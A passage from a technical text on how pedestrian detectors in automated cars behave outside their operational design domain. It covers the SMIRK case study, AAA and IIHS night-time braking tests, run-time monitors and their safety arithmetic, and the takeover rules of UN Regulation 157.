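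Engineers often plan for the worst of these. Kläs and colleagues, for example, assume that a detector always fails outside its tested conditions. This keeps the calculation cautious, but learning the real failure rate still requires testing the detector outside the ODD. Even good results may not justify a wider ODD. Suppose a car avoids the dummy in all ten of its night runs on a test track. By the formula for a clean record, it could still fail in up to 26% of such runs, so its manufacturer could reasonably leave night out of the ODD.

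### Boxes and scores for unfamiliar images

A fixed detector still produces output outside its ODD, because it can compute that output from the pixel values of any image in the right format. SMIRK's detector would process a picture of a snowstorm with the same 191 layers it uses for a picture of a clear road. It would return a list of boxes, perhaps an empty one, and has no output to indicate that the image is unfamiliar.

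The confidence score does not fill this gap. Many detectors first compute a number *a*, which can take any value, and then convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*)).

Training raises *a* for people and lowers it for background, but only on the training images. Suppose a detector relies on a single measurement *v*, the contrast between an upright shape and its surroundings. The training images were all taken in daylight, and in them people have a *v* of about 0.8 and the background about 0.2. The detector learns *a* = 10(*v* − 0.5), so a typical person scores 0.95 and typical background 0.05.

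At night, a reflective post in the headlights might have a *v* of 1.5, far above anything in the training data. It scores 0.99995, higher than a typical person, because it differs from the training images in the direction the detector associates with people. Someone in a dark coat might have a *v* of 0.1 and score 0.02. The second error is harder to notice, because the program discards the low-scoring box and the output looks the same as for an empty road. Real detectors combine thousands of measurements, but the formula does not lower an image's score for being unfamiliar.

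SMIRK's detector made confident mistakes in testing. Borg and colleagues added about 1,000 images of cones and spheres, which the detector had not seen in training, to the internal test data. Subtracting their results for human figures from the totals shows that the detector alone returned 688 pedestrian boxes for these shapes, about two for every three images. Every box scored at least 0.448, the same threshold used for real people. In the verification data, about 1,000 images of cubes and pyramids produced 456 such boxes. The anomaly detector rejected all of them, but no one could have told from the scores alone that the shapes were new to the detector. The team treats these shapes as objects that can appear inside the ODD, so this problem can also occur within the domain.

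### Changes in the images and changes in the labels

A detector should draw a box around a woman in a dark coat whether she crosses the road at noon or at ten at night, but the pixel values in the two images are very different. This kind of change, where the inputs differ but the correct answer stays the same, is called covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues illustrate it with a diagram in which the new examples lie closer to the boundary between two classes. At night, a person can look more like the background, so a small error is enough for the detector to classify them as background.

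Hodge and colleagues list causes of shift other than darkness, including rain or fog heavier than the developers planned for, cameras that start to produce blurred images, and mountings that wear out and vibrate. Another cause is bias in the original data, because some situations are too dangerous or too expensive to record. Not all of these shifts take the car outside its ODD, since a car with a blurred camera may still be on a permitted road in permitted weather. In each case, though, the developers know the right answer and can collect and label images of the new condition.

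A shift in meaning is different because the right answer is unsettled. Suppose the developers wrote their labelling rules for people on foot and never decided how to treat wheelchair users. Honda's *Collision Mitigation Braking System (CMBS)*, part of an online owner's manual, groups wheelchairs with small motorcycles and sidecars as specially shaped vehicles that may limit detection. Another developer might label a wheelchair user as a pedestrian. If a detector returned no box for that person, a test using this label would count a miss, while a test that excluded wheelchair users would count the result as correct.

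More images of wheelchair users do not help until someone writes a rule for labelling them, because the labels will contradict each other. If annotators label 60% of wheelchair users as pedestrians, training with a common loss function pushes the detector's scores for them towards 0.6, or towards 0.4 if the share is only 40%. With SMIRK's threshold of 0.448, the system would brake in the first case but not in the second, although nobody had decided that it should ignore people in wheelchairs.

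### Distant children in SMIRK

Borg and colleagues published one measurement from outside SMIRK's domain. The detector found the child in 99.4% of images within 80 metres, but in 76.0% of images beyond that distance.

Much of this fall occurs because the child takes up so few pixels, with a height of only about 11 pixels at 100 metres. An adult is about 16 pixels high at that distance, and the system found the two adult figures in 33,678 of 33,688 images beyond 80 metres (99.97%). Being outside the stated limit therefore made almost no difference for adults.

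The unfamiliar size of the most distant children may also have contributed. The detector was trained only on adults at distances up to about 100 metres, so these children were smaller in the image than anyone in its training data. Its 99.4% success rate with children nearer the car suggests that training only on adults did little harm by itself. The data cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar size from that of lost detail.

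Some of the misses may also be badly fitting boxes rather than complete failures to detect the child. The detector produced 507 false positives in images of children beyond 80 metres. If each was a box around a child whom the test also counted as missed, the detector located the child, at least roughly, in about 79% of the images. The anomaly detector did not change the miss rate at this range, because all the correct detections it rejected in the verification data were within 50 metres, inside the ODD.

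This is a mild departure from the domain, since the road, light and weather stayed the same. Fog is a larger one. In the experiment by Abedi and colleagues, the detector trained only on clear scenes scored 4.4 points lower for people in synthetic fog than the one trained on labelled foggy images, so it was weaker there but still useful. Neither experiment involved a real car in real bad conditions. The evidence on darkness is more direct.

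### Production cars at night

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, tested four 2019-model saloon cars with a dummy adult crossing the road (*Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection*, 2019). By day, at 32 km/h, the cars avoided the dummy in 40% of runs. AAA found the systems ineffective at night. In 16 runs at 40 km/h, none of the cars gave a warning or braked, and all of them hit the dummy.

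AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes a repeat of the night test with newer versions of the same four models. The cars approached at 40 km/h with low beams and no street lighting, while the dummy crossed at walking pace. If the car gave a warning, the test driver released the accelerator but did not brake. The engineers also ran the test in daylight, and with the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that road workers wear, made of fluorescent and reflective material. The table shows how many of five runs ended without an impact.

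| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility clothing | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

When the dummy wore ordinary clothing, the cars avoided 60% of the night collisions, up from none in 2019. The results varied widely between cars. The Camry avoided the dummy in every run, while the Malibu hit it in four of its five night runs with ordinary clothing.

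The Malibu's main problem was that it responded too late. It first warned of the dummy at an average distance of 18.5 metres by day but only 10.8 metres at night, and in one night run it did not respond at all. Stopping from 40 km/h takes more than 6 metres even with very hard braking, so responding a few metres late can cause a collision. In three of the runs the car braked but still hit the dummy, once at only 11 km/h. A test that recorded only whether the car responded would greatly overstate its performance.

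The Model 3 performed better at night than in daylight. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the car gave a warning in all five runs but never applied the emergency brakes. When the driver released the accelerator, the electric motor slowed the car enough to avoid the dummy in three runs, but in the other two the car hit it at about 26 km/h. At night the car braked in all five runs and avoided the dummy in four. Since the car warned of the dummy every time, the daytime failures probably arose after detection, in the software that decides whether to brake.

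These improvements are not yet clear in crash statistics. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, cites earlier IIHS research which found that pedestrian braking reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had a negligible effect on dark roads. That research covers older cars than AAA's latest test. About 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, so a safety case limited to daylight would leave out the conditions in which most of them occur.

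### Clothing that people can see and cars may miss

Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 models at 40 km/h with an adult dummy crossing in the dark. The dummy wore black clothes, black clothes with a reflective jacket, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. Light towers provided no extra light, 10 lux or 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends for a crosswalk. IIHS published the average reduction in speed for each combination with low beams:

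| Car and added light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
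| Subaru Forester, 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its trials, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in 2%. The Forester's results show that a production car could handle these conditions in 2023, so darkness and reflective clothing alone cannot explain the other two cars' failures.

More light helped both weaker cars when the dummy wore black. With high beams and no road lighting, the CR-V slowed by 40% and the CX-5 by 68%. More light did not always help when the dummy wore other clothes. The CR-V slowed less for a dummy in white at 20 lux than at 10. Reflective strips on moving joints let drivers quickly recognise a walking person, but neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all for a dummy wearing them. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate, or the detection algorithms too brittle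 for the varied appearance of people at night, but they could not determine which from their tests.

The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's standard night test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. That rating was a poor guide to its performance with reflective clothing, so developers have good reason to test more than one outfit before claiming that a system works at night.

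AAA's later results are partly consistent with this. At night, the Accord responded in three of five runs with ordinary clothing and in none of the five with high-visibility clothing. If clothing made no difference, all three responses would fall among the ordinary-clothing runs about one time in 12, so this is weak evidence on its own. The CR-V's failures with reflective clothing make the evidence more convincing, although the two cars may use different software. None of the other three cars avoided fewer collisions with high-visibility clothing, and the Malibu and the Model 3 did better with it at night. High-visibility clothing therefore does not defeat pedestrian detection in every car, but a road worker cannot know which kind of car is approaching.

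### What the manufacturers had excluded

Whether these failures were inside or outside the domain depends on the limits each manufacturer had set. Honda appears to have declared darkness as a limit. Its online manual warns that the system may not detect pedestrians at night, and *CMBS Limitations*, a similar Honda manual page, also lists darkness. Both mention strong light reflected onto a pedestrian, but neither mentions reflective clothing. Neither gives a model or year, so they may not apply to the cars that AAA and IIHS tested.

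If they do apply, and night counts as excluded, both Hondas' night failures were outside the stated domain whatever the dummy wore, because an ODD requires all its conditions to hold at once. But a warning in a manual is not clearly an exclusion. Honda lists bad weather, dirt on the sensors and overheating among the reasons the system may switch itself off, but not darkness. The system stays on at night, so an owner could reasonably conclude that Honda means it to work then, if less reliably.

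Reading every warning as an exclusion would also leave very little of the domain. Honda's list includes hills, bends, the shadows of trees, groups of pedestrians, people who are running or have their hands raised, and anyone pushing a bicycle or a pushchair. Few journeys through a town would avoid all of these for long. AAA found that manuals commonly also warn that the system may fail to respond in any driving environment. If that warning were read as an exclusion, every failure would fall outside the domain.

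Kia's *Limitations of Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist* mentions clothing or equipment that makes a pedestrian difficult to detect, but does not specify which clothes cause trouble. Drivers therefore cannot use this warning, whereas they can see when it is dark. In a press release about its first tests, AAA (2019) advised drivers to read the manual, be especially careful at night and treat pedestrian detection only as a backup.

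AAA's 2025 report and IIHS's account of its tests do not state which conditions each manufacturer had excluded, so we cannot tell from the test results alone whether the night failures of the Malibu, the Model 3 and the CX-5 happened inside the domain. A manual would not settle what the law requires of a car at night, either. The Model 3's two daytime collisions were almost certainly failures inside the domain. The road was straight and dry, the light was good, and an upright adult dummy in ordinary clothes crossed at walking pace. An ODD that excluded this situation would exclude most of the situations pedestrian braking is meant for.

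## How a car can tell that it has left the domain

A fixed detector returns boxes and scores in fog or darkness just as it does on a clear day, so the car needs another component, called a run-time monitor, to detect that conditions have changed. An ODD monitor compares measurements such as position, speed, rain and light with the limits in the ODD. An out-of-distribution detector estimates how far the camera image differs from the training images.

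### What each monitor misses

If SMIRK had both monitors and its car drove at 90 km/h on a clear, empty road, only the ODD monitor would raise an alarm, because the speed would be outside the ODD while the camera images would still resemble the training images. If the car slowed to 60 km/h and met a road worker, only the out-of-distribution detector might respond, because the ODD permits road workers but the training images show none.

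*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) adds a third kind of monitor, which looks for inputs that the model handles badly, whether or not they resemble the training data. The paper's application is runway detection for landing aircraft, but the problem also occurs in SMIRK, whose detector often misses people at the edge of the image. Neither of the other monitors would respond to these people, because the ODD permits them and the training data contain them.

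An ODD monitor is fairly easy to test, because each attribute has a limit and a measurement. The main difficulty is sensor error. If an ODD permits up to 2 millimetres of rain an hour and the rain sensor can be wrong by 0.5, the alarm has to sound at a reading of 1.5 to catch every real exit. It will then sometimes sound when the true figure is just above 1. Developers also need to set a lower reading for switching the alarm off, or it will switch on and off whenever the reading hovers around 1.5.

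*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that ODD monitors can also detect a limit before the car reaches it. If a map shows that the permitted road ends in 500 metres, a car at 70 km/h has about 26 seconds to prepare. An out-of-distribution detector cannot give this warning, because the images look familiar until the road changes.

A car has instruments to measure its speed, but no ordinary sensor for attributes such as "open green fields" or "no surrounding traffic". *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, to describe driving scenes by attributes from ISO 34503. This could fill some of the gaps, but a model that relies on the same camera as the pedestrian detector may fail at the same time, for instance when dirt covers the lens.

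*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a method that uses a data set to learn under which conditions an object detector worked reliably. The method turns these conditions into a readable ODD specification that the car can monitor. The resulting limits should fit the detector better than limits that engineers choose in advance, but the method can learn only from conditions that occur in the data.

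### How SMIRK's anomaly detector works

SMIRK has no ODD monitor. Its anomaly detector is an out-of-distribution detector based on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and then rebuild it. As Borg and colleagues describe it, the check has five steps:

1. The program cuts out the contents of the detected box and stretches them to the average proportions of a pedestrian in the development data.
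2. The first half of the network, the encoder, compresses this cut-out by 96.66%, to 1,024 numbers. The original must therefore consist of about 30,700 numbers.
3. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the cut-out from the 1,024 numbers.
4. The program computes the mean squared error between the original and the rebuilt version.
5. If the error is above 0.004, the program rejects the detection.

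With x₁ to xₙ for the original values and x′₁ to x′ₙ for the rebuilt ones, the error is

*E* = [(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ)²] / *n*.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. If every rebuilt value is off by 0.05, the error is 0.0025 and the program accepts the detection. If every value is off by 0.1, the error is 0.01 and the program rejects it.

The method depends on compression. The 1,024 numbers cannot hold every detail, so training favours features that many training images share, and an object without those features should come out distorted. But a plain object may be easy to rebuild even if the training data contained nothing like it, and an ordinary person in a patterned coat may be hard to rebuild.

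Borg and colleagues set the limit at 0.004 so that the number of rejected images roughly equalled the number of outliers in their validation data. If the outliers were the cylinders, which appear in 0.23% of the development images, the limit depends on about 64 images of a single shape. Matching the totals also does not ensure that the rejected images are the ones with cylinders.

### From the whole image to the object

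In an early version, the autoencoder processed the whole camera image. This gave promising results for large changes, such as nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not pick out strange objects, because the error is averaged over all the pixels. SMIRK's images have 752 × 480 = 360,960 pixels, and a distant figure 20 pixels high and 8 wide covers only 160 of them. Even if the autoencoder got all of those pixels wrong by 0.5, the error for the whole image would rise by only about 0.0001. Darkness changes almost every pixel, so it raises the average much more.

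The team then tried three ways of isolating the object: cutting out a square around its centre, padding the whole box with grey to make a square, and stretching the box to a standard shape. Stretching worked best, and the final version uses it.

This choice removed the check for night and fog. It also limits the anomaly detector to what the pedestrian detector has already found. If fog hides a person completely, the pedestrian detector returns no box, the anomaly detector has nothing to process, and the car continues without an alarm. Borg and colleagues expect future designs to combine several selections from the image, which could restore the check on the whole scene.

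The final version also checks only objects at least 10 metres away. At closer range, the autoencoder could not reliably separate cylinders from people, probably because the training data contained few close-up images. The team also tested minimum distances of 20 and 30 metres. The separation was very good at 30 metres, but that limit would have left many more detections unchecked.

### The cost in missed pedestrians

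The verification data show what SMIRK gained and lost by adding the anomaly detector. The last three rows of the table cover all distances.

| | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| False positives within 80 metres | 330 | 23 |
| Misses within 50 metres | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) |
| Misses in images of men | 54 | 2,600 |
| Misses in images of children | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Misses in images of women | 74 | 87 |

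One of the paper's tables has 2,972 misses within 50 metres. This is almost certainly a misprint for 2,927, because the other tables have 2,927 and 2,972 is the number within 80 metres.

Within 80 metres, the anomaly detector removed 307 false positives but also rejected 2,762 correct detections, about nine for every false positive. This ratio would be different on a real road. The verification data contain about 200 images of people for every image of a cube or pyramid, so the detector had many more chances to reject a person wrongly than to reject a shape correctly.

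The slice for men accounts for 2,546 of the wrong rejections. Borg and colleagues do not say which male figure this slice contains, but their data split suggests that it is the road worker. If so, most of the wrong rejections are failures inside the domain.

The road worker's absence from the training data cannot be the whole explanation, because the woman and the child were also absent and the anomaly detector rarely rejected them. Clothing is a plausible reason. The woman wore business clothes, and the three training figures wore casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder may have reconstructed the worker's clothes less accurately. The data include only one figure of each kind, which is too few to confirm this.

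On average, SMIRK stays within its limit of 7% misses at distances up to 50 metres, but it probably exceeds that limit for the road worker. The two adult figures appear in about 58,000 images at that range. If half of those images show the worker, SMIRK misses him in about 9% of his images. Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome slice and show that SMIRK meets the limit for them, with 0.81% misses. They do not report the same check for men.

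In this case, SMIRK's requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance conflicts with its requirement to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. The anomaly detector measures only how hard a cut-out is to rebuild, so it cannot separate a false positive from a real person in unfamiliar clothes. Raising the limit to accept more of these people would also accept more false positives.

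### "Once an anomaly, always an anomaly"

Borg and colleagues describe a rule that SMIRK never reconsiders a rejected object. If the anomaly detector rejects a person at 40 metres, SMIRK ignores that person for the rest of the approach, including the last 10 metres, where the anomaly detector would no longer have checked them.

The rule can turn a small error rate per image into a much larger one per person. If the anomaly detector had an independent 9% chance of rejecting the road worker in each image, it would reject him at least once in ten images about 61% of the time. But the errors are not independent. SMIRK misses 1.95% of people within 80 metres. If those misses were scattered at random, about 0.4% of runs of five images would contain two or more. The measured share is 2.3%, so the misses tend to cluster. As a result, fewer people are affected, but SMIRK misses each of them several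 times in a row.

The danger also depends on the car's speed. At 70 km/h, SMIRK makes its first check about 78 metres from a standing person. The anomaly detector made all its wrong rejections within 50 metres, so braking should have begun before the car gets that close. Below 45 km/h, the four-second warning comes within 50 metres, so the anomaly detector can reject the person in the first image and prevent the car from braking at all.

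SMIRK's system tests provide little evidence about this. Four of the 25 tests with pedestrians used the road worker, and SMIRK braked at the first possible image in all four. Even with a 9% chance of rejection in each test, SMIRK would pass all four about 69% of the time.

### Monitoring the whole scene over time

SMIRK's anomaly detector checks individual objects, while a separate monitor for the whole image could detect night and fog. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (Sämann and Gross, 2023) describes such a monitor for a network that classifies every pixel in a street scene. The trained network stays unchanged, and a second decoder rebuilds the camera image from the network's internal values.

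They trained the network and the decoder on 2,392 simulated images of dawn. They then tested the monitor on 1,775 other dawn images and 13,921 images of different conditions, including night, fog, rain and winter. They measured how well the decoder rebuilt each image in decibels:

quality = 10 × log₁₀(1 / mean squared error).

A higher value means a smaller error. Most dawn images scored between 18 and 22 decibels and most of the others between 13 and 20, so an image that scored 19 could belong to either group. When Sämann and Gross averaged the scores of 50 consecutive images, the averages for the two groups no longer overlapped.

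The data contained five images a second, so 50 images took ten seconds. A car at 70 km/h covers 194 metres in that time. This delay is acceptable at dusk but could be too long when the car enters a fog bank. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring over different lengths of time, because some changes happen suddenly and others slowly.

The perfect separation is also based on few independent results, because the dawn test images make only about 35 separate groups of 50. By the formula for a clean record, 35 groups without a false alarm are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 8%, or about 30 false alarms an hour.

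Sämann and Gross found that the score was much better at detecting a change of conditions than at predicting the network's accuracy. For individual images outside the training conditions, accuracy even fell slightly as the quality of the rebuilt image rose. An image that is easy to rebuild can still be hard to interpret, so developers cannot treat a low rebuilding error as evidence that the detector is working.

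### Predicting when the detector will miss someone

A more direct approach is to train a monitor on the detector's own mistakes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch did this in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) for a YOLO detector newer than SMIRK's. They used about 64,000 labelled photographs containing people and marked each one unsafe if the detector had missed anyone in it. Unlike SMIRK's anomaly detector, their monitor examines the whole image and can raise an alarm even when the detector has returned no boxes.

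The monitor compares two descriptions of the same image, one from the detector's internal values and one from DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained on unlabeled images. It converts each description into a vector of 64 numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Training makes the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones.

The monitor accepts an image only if the cosine is above 0.843, an angle of less than about 33 degrees. Two random arrows in so many dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, so if an unfamiliar image makes either description meaningless, the monitor will probably raise an alarm. This is a safer default than a confidence score provides.

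The researchers tested the monitor on 2,693 other photographs, with its threshold set for a false alarm rate of 5%. The table shows the share of people that the detector found in the images each monitor accepted.

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Photographs with rain, snow or fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 84.5% | 71.4% |
| Three established out-of-distribution methods | 65.1–65.5% | 67.3–68.3% |

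The established methods hardly helped with ordinary photographs. This makes sense, because the detector's misses there occur in familiar kinds of image, and a monitor that detects only unfamiliar images will not find them. The new method's advantage was much smaller in bad weather, which suggests that what it learned about the detector's mistakes only partly applies to new conditions.

The photographs come from a general collection, not from cars, so the figures do not show how well the monitor would work on a road. The measure also ignores everyone in the rejected images. A detector is more likely to miss someone in a crowded scene, so a monitor can improve its result by rejecting such scenes. In a car, such a monitor might raise most of its alarms on busy streets, where people most need protection. Even in the images the monitor accepted, the detector missed 15.5% of people.

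A second model also needs computing time. Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Demo Abstract*, ran an out-of-distribution detector as a monitor on a toy robot in a miniature town, with rubber ducks as obstacles and falling confetti as snow. The monitor always responded within 800 milliseconds and stopped the robot in time. But the object detector, which took 163 milliseconds on its own, became much slower when it shared the small computer with the monitor and the steering program. A real car has far more computing power, but its developers still need to measure the object detector's speed with every monitor running.

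### Monitors in the safety calculation

A safety case needs to show how much a monitor reduces the risk. Kläs and colleagues start from the law of total probability, which divides failures into those inside and outside the intended scope:

P(failure) = P(failure | inside) × P(inside) + P(failure | outside) × P(outside).

They again assume that the detector always fails outside the scope, and then take away the cases that a monitor detects. Let *r* be the failure rate in tests and *q* the share of use outside the scope. If monitors detect a share *d*_in of the failures inside the scope and a share *d*_out of the use outside it, then

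P(undetected failure) ≤ *r*(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*_in) + *q*(1 − *d*_out).

Kläs and colleagues write the first term as *r*(1 − *q* − *d*_in), which gives almost the same result when *q* is small.

In their stop sign example, with its target of 0.2% and 0.05% of use outside the scope, the scope is public roads in Germany. They suppose that half of the use outside it happens abroad and that a GPS check detects 99% of that half. The other half, such as German signs with a new design, goes undetected. The detection rate for all use outside the scope is then

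*d*_out = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495.

A second monitor looks for failures inside Germany. In the example, it detects 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%, but Kläs and colleagues assume it detects only 30%, to allow for chance. The table shows the highest failure rate the detector could have in tests and still meet the target.

| Monitors included in the calculation | Highest permitted failure rate in tests |
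|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Monitor for failures inside Germany | 0.21% |
| The same monitor and the GPS check | 0.25% |

The calculation counts every detected case as safe, so it holds only if the car responds safely to each alarm.

### Can developers measure detection of the unknown?

Kläs and colleagues accept a numerical estimate for the GPS check because developers can estimate how often cars cross the border and how reliably GPS detects it. They reject such estimates for out-of-distribution detectors. Developers have representative data only from inside the scope, so they can measure how often a detector raises a false alarm but not how often it misses an unfamiliar input. Developers can compare two detectors on a chosen set of strange images, but this does not give them a detection rate for the road. Kläs and colleagues still recommend these detectors as a last line of defence.

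Developers can collect strange images and test an anomaly detector on them, but good results are weak evidence that it will reject other kinds of object. SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected every box around a cone, sphere, cube or pyramid, although none of these shapes appeared in the training data. That test covered only four kinds of object, and even if they were a random sample of everything a car might meet, rejecting all four would be compatible with missing up to 53% of other kinds. Hodge and colleagues warn that models can perform well on known outliers and poorly on new ones.

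Artificial outliers could make the sample larger. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) applies them to street scenes. Artificial outliers may well improve a detector, but they do not answer the objection, because their frequencies depend on the program that generated them rather than on what cars encounter.

A random sample of real driving is a better test of the monitor. People could inspect recordings from a fleet, mark the encounters outside the domain and count how many the monitor detected. To show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 99% of them, they would need about 300 such encounters, all detected. If 0.05% of encounters fall outside the domain, they would have to inspect about 600,000 to find that many. A large fleet could record 600,000 encounters in days, but inspecting them would take far longer.

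This would give an absolute detection rate for conditions that cars already encounter. It would not cover a sign that someone designs next year, and it would require a clear rule for what counts as outside the domain. An ODD can provide that rule for rain or location, but two inspectors may disagree about whether a person's coat is unlike the training data.

Developers can measure how well a monitor predicts failures, as Zimmermann and colleagues do, because labelled data contain both successes and failures. This gives a value for *d*_in, and Kläs and colleagues include it in their formula. It does not give a value for *d*_out, because a monitor trained on failures inside the scope may not recognise those outside it.

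The objection therefore holds for conditions that nobody has sampled, but how much it matters depends on *q*. In the stop sign example, even a monitor that perfectly detected use outside the scope would raise the permitted failure rate in tests only from 0.25% to 0.29%. Developers can set the unknown part of *d*_out to zero with little effect on the calculation, and still run the out-of-distribution detector in the car.

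If 0.3% of use fell outside the scope, that share alone would exceed the 0.2% target, and no test result could be good enough unless monitors detected more than a third of this use. The developers could not show that an out-of-distribution detector does this in conditions they had not sampled, so they would need to prevent more of the out-of-scope use or detect it with measurements they can test, such as location, speed and rain.

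## What the car and driver must do at the boundary

A monitor that detects an ODD exit protects people only if the car or its driver then responds safely. The possible responses depend on who is driving when the monitor raises the alarm.

| System | Who is driving | What has to happen at an ODD exit |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking (Level 0) | The driver | The driver carries on, usually without knowing that the braking system has left its domain |
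| Supervised driver assistance (Level 2) | The system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises | The driver has to notice the problem and take over at once, with or without a warning |
| Conditional automation (Level 3) | The system | The system asks the driver to take over and keeps driving until the driver does so or the car has stopped |
| Driverless car (Level 4) | The system | The system has to reach a safe stop by itself |

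Of the systems that use a pedestrian detector, emergency braking depends on it least at the boundary, because the driver is still watching the road. If fog hides a pedestrian from the camera, the driver can respond as in a car without the system. In a Level 3 car, the driver may be watching a film, so the detector has to keep finding people until the driver takes over. The safety case for such a car therefore has to cover both the conditions in which the driver may switch the system on and the worse conditions the car may meet before the handover is complete.

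### The takeover sequence in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets time limits for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function that steers a car within its lane and controls its speed up to 130 km/h. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. Drivers can use the function only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and where the two directions of traffic are physically separated.

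A transition demand is the system's request for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a standstill. The distances below assume that the car holds 130 km/h until the manoeuvre begins and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, normally the hardest braking the system should aim for.

| Time since the demand | What the system has to do | Distance covered |
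|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Give a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and stop any film or game on the car's screens | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning and add a vibration or similar signal | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Start the minimum risk manoeuvre and switch on the hazard lights | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | Hold the car at a standstill | 524 m |

For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the car's route, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, it must come at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

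Bad weather, road works and missing lane markings count as unplanned events, and the system must issue the takeover demand as soon as it detects one. A car that enters a fog bank will therefore drive outside its domain for at least ten seconds if the driver does nothing. During this time it must adapt its speed to the fog but normally may not stop. If its monitor also took ten seconds to recognise the fog, like the one by Sämann and Gross, a car that kept its speed for all twenty seconds and then braked to a stop would travel about 885 metres after entering the fog.

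The ten seconds are a minimum, which gives the driver time to respond. The regulation sets no deadline for starting the manoeuvre. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the system may start the manoeuvre immediately.

The system also has to check that the driver is available. It needs at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a head movement, from the last 30 seconds. Without them it has to warn the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it has to make a transition demand. A driver who fell asleep just after giving both signs could therefore sleep for 55 seconds before the car began to stop, even if the system met every time limit. At 130 km/h, the car would travel more than two kilometres in total before coming to a standstill.

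When a driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the system hands over only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze. The driver can also take over by steering, braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. After the handover, the car must not automatically switch to partial assistance that keeps steering or controlling speed, because the driver could mistake it for automation. Emergency braking has to stay on, so a pedestrian detector that serves both automated driving and emergency braking may keep working in conditions outside the domain of one of them.

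### Stopping without a driver

A driverless car has no driver to hand control to, so the European Union exempts fully automated vehicles from its requirements on monitoring the driver's availability. The car has to detect the boundary early enough to avoid it or stop before it. Otherwise, it has to complete the stop in conditions its developers may not have tested.

Where the car stops matters as much as the braking. Regulation 157 requires the system to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or, if the car cannot change lanes, its own lane. Manufacturers may allow speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in the United States in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance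 engaged. The crashes show how dangerous a stationary car can be on a fast road, but Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so we cannot tell whether a limit of the domain caused them.

A car that pulls onto the hard shoulder in fog may be steering towards people standing there after a breakdown, just when its camera is least reliable. Developers who plan for the car to stop on the hard shoulder need to test the pedestrian detector there, in the weather that would make the car pull over.

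### Why emergency braking has no safe default

A Level 3 or Level 4 system controls the car's speed throughout the journey, so it can slow down gradually when a detection is uncertain. An emergency brake acts only in the last few seconds before a possible collision, when it must either respond to an uncertain detection and risk ghost braking, or ignore the detection and risk missing a pedestrian.

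Let *p* be the probability that a doubtful detection is a person on a collision course. Let *M* be the expected harm if the system does not brake for that person, allowing for the chance that the driver will, and let *G* be the expected harm of braking hard for nothing. Braking is the better choice if

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*G*, which means *p* > *G*/(*M* + *G*).

If *M* is 20 times *G*, the system should brake whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

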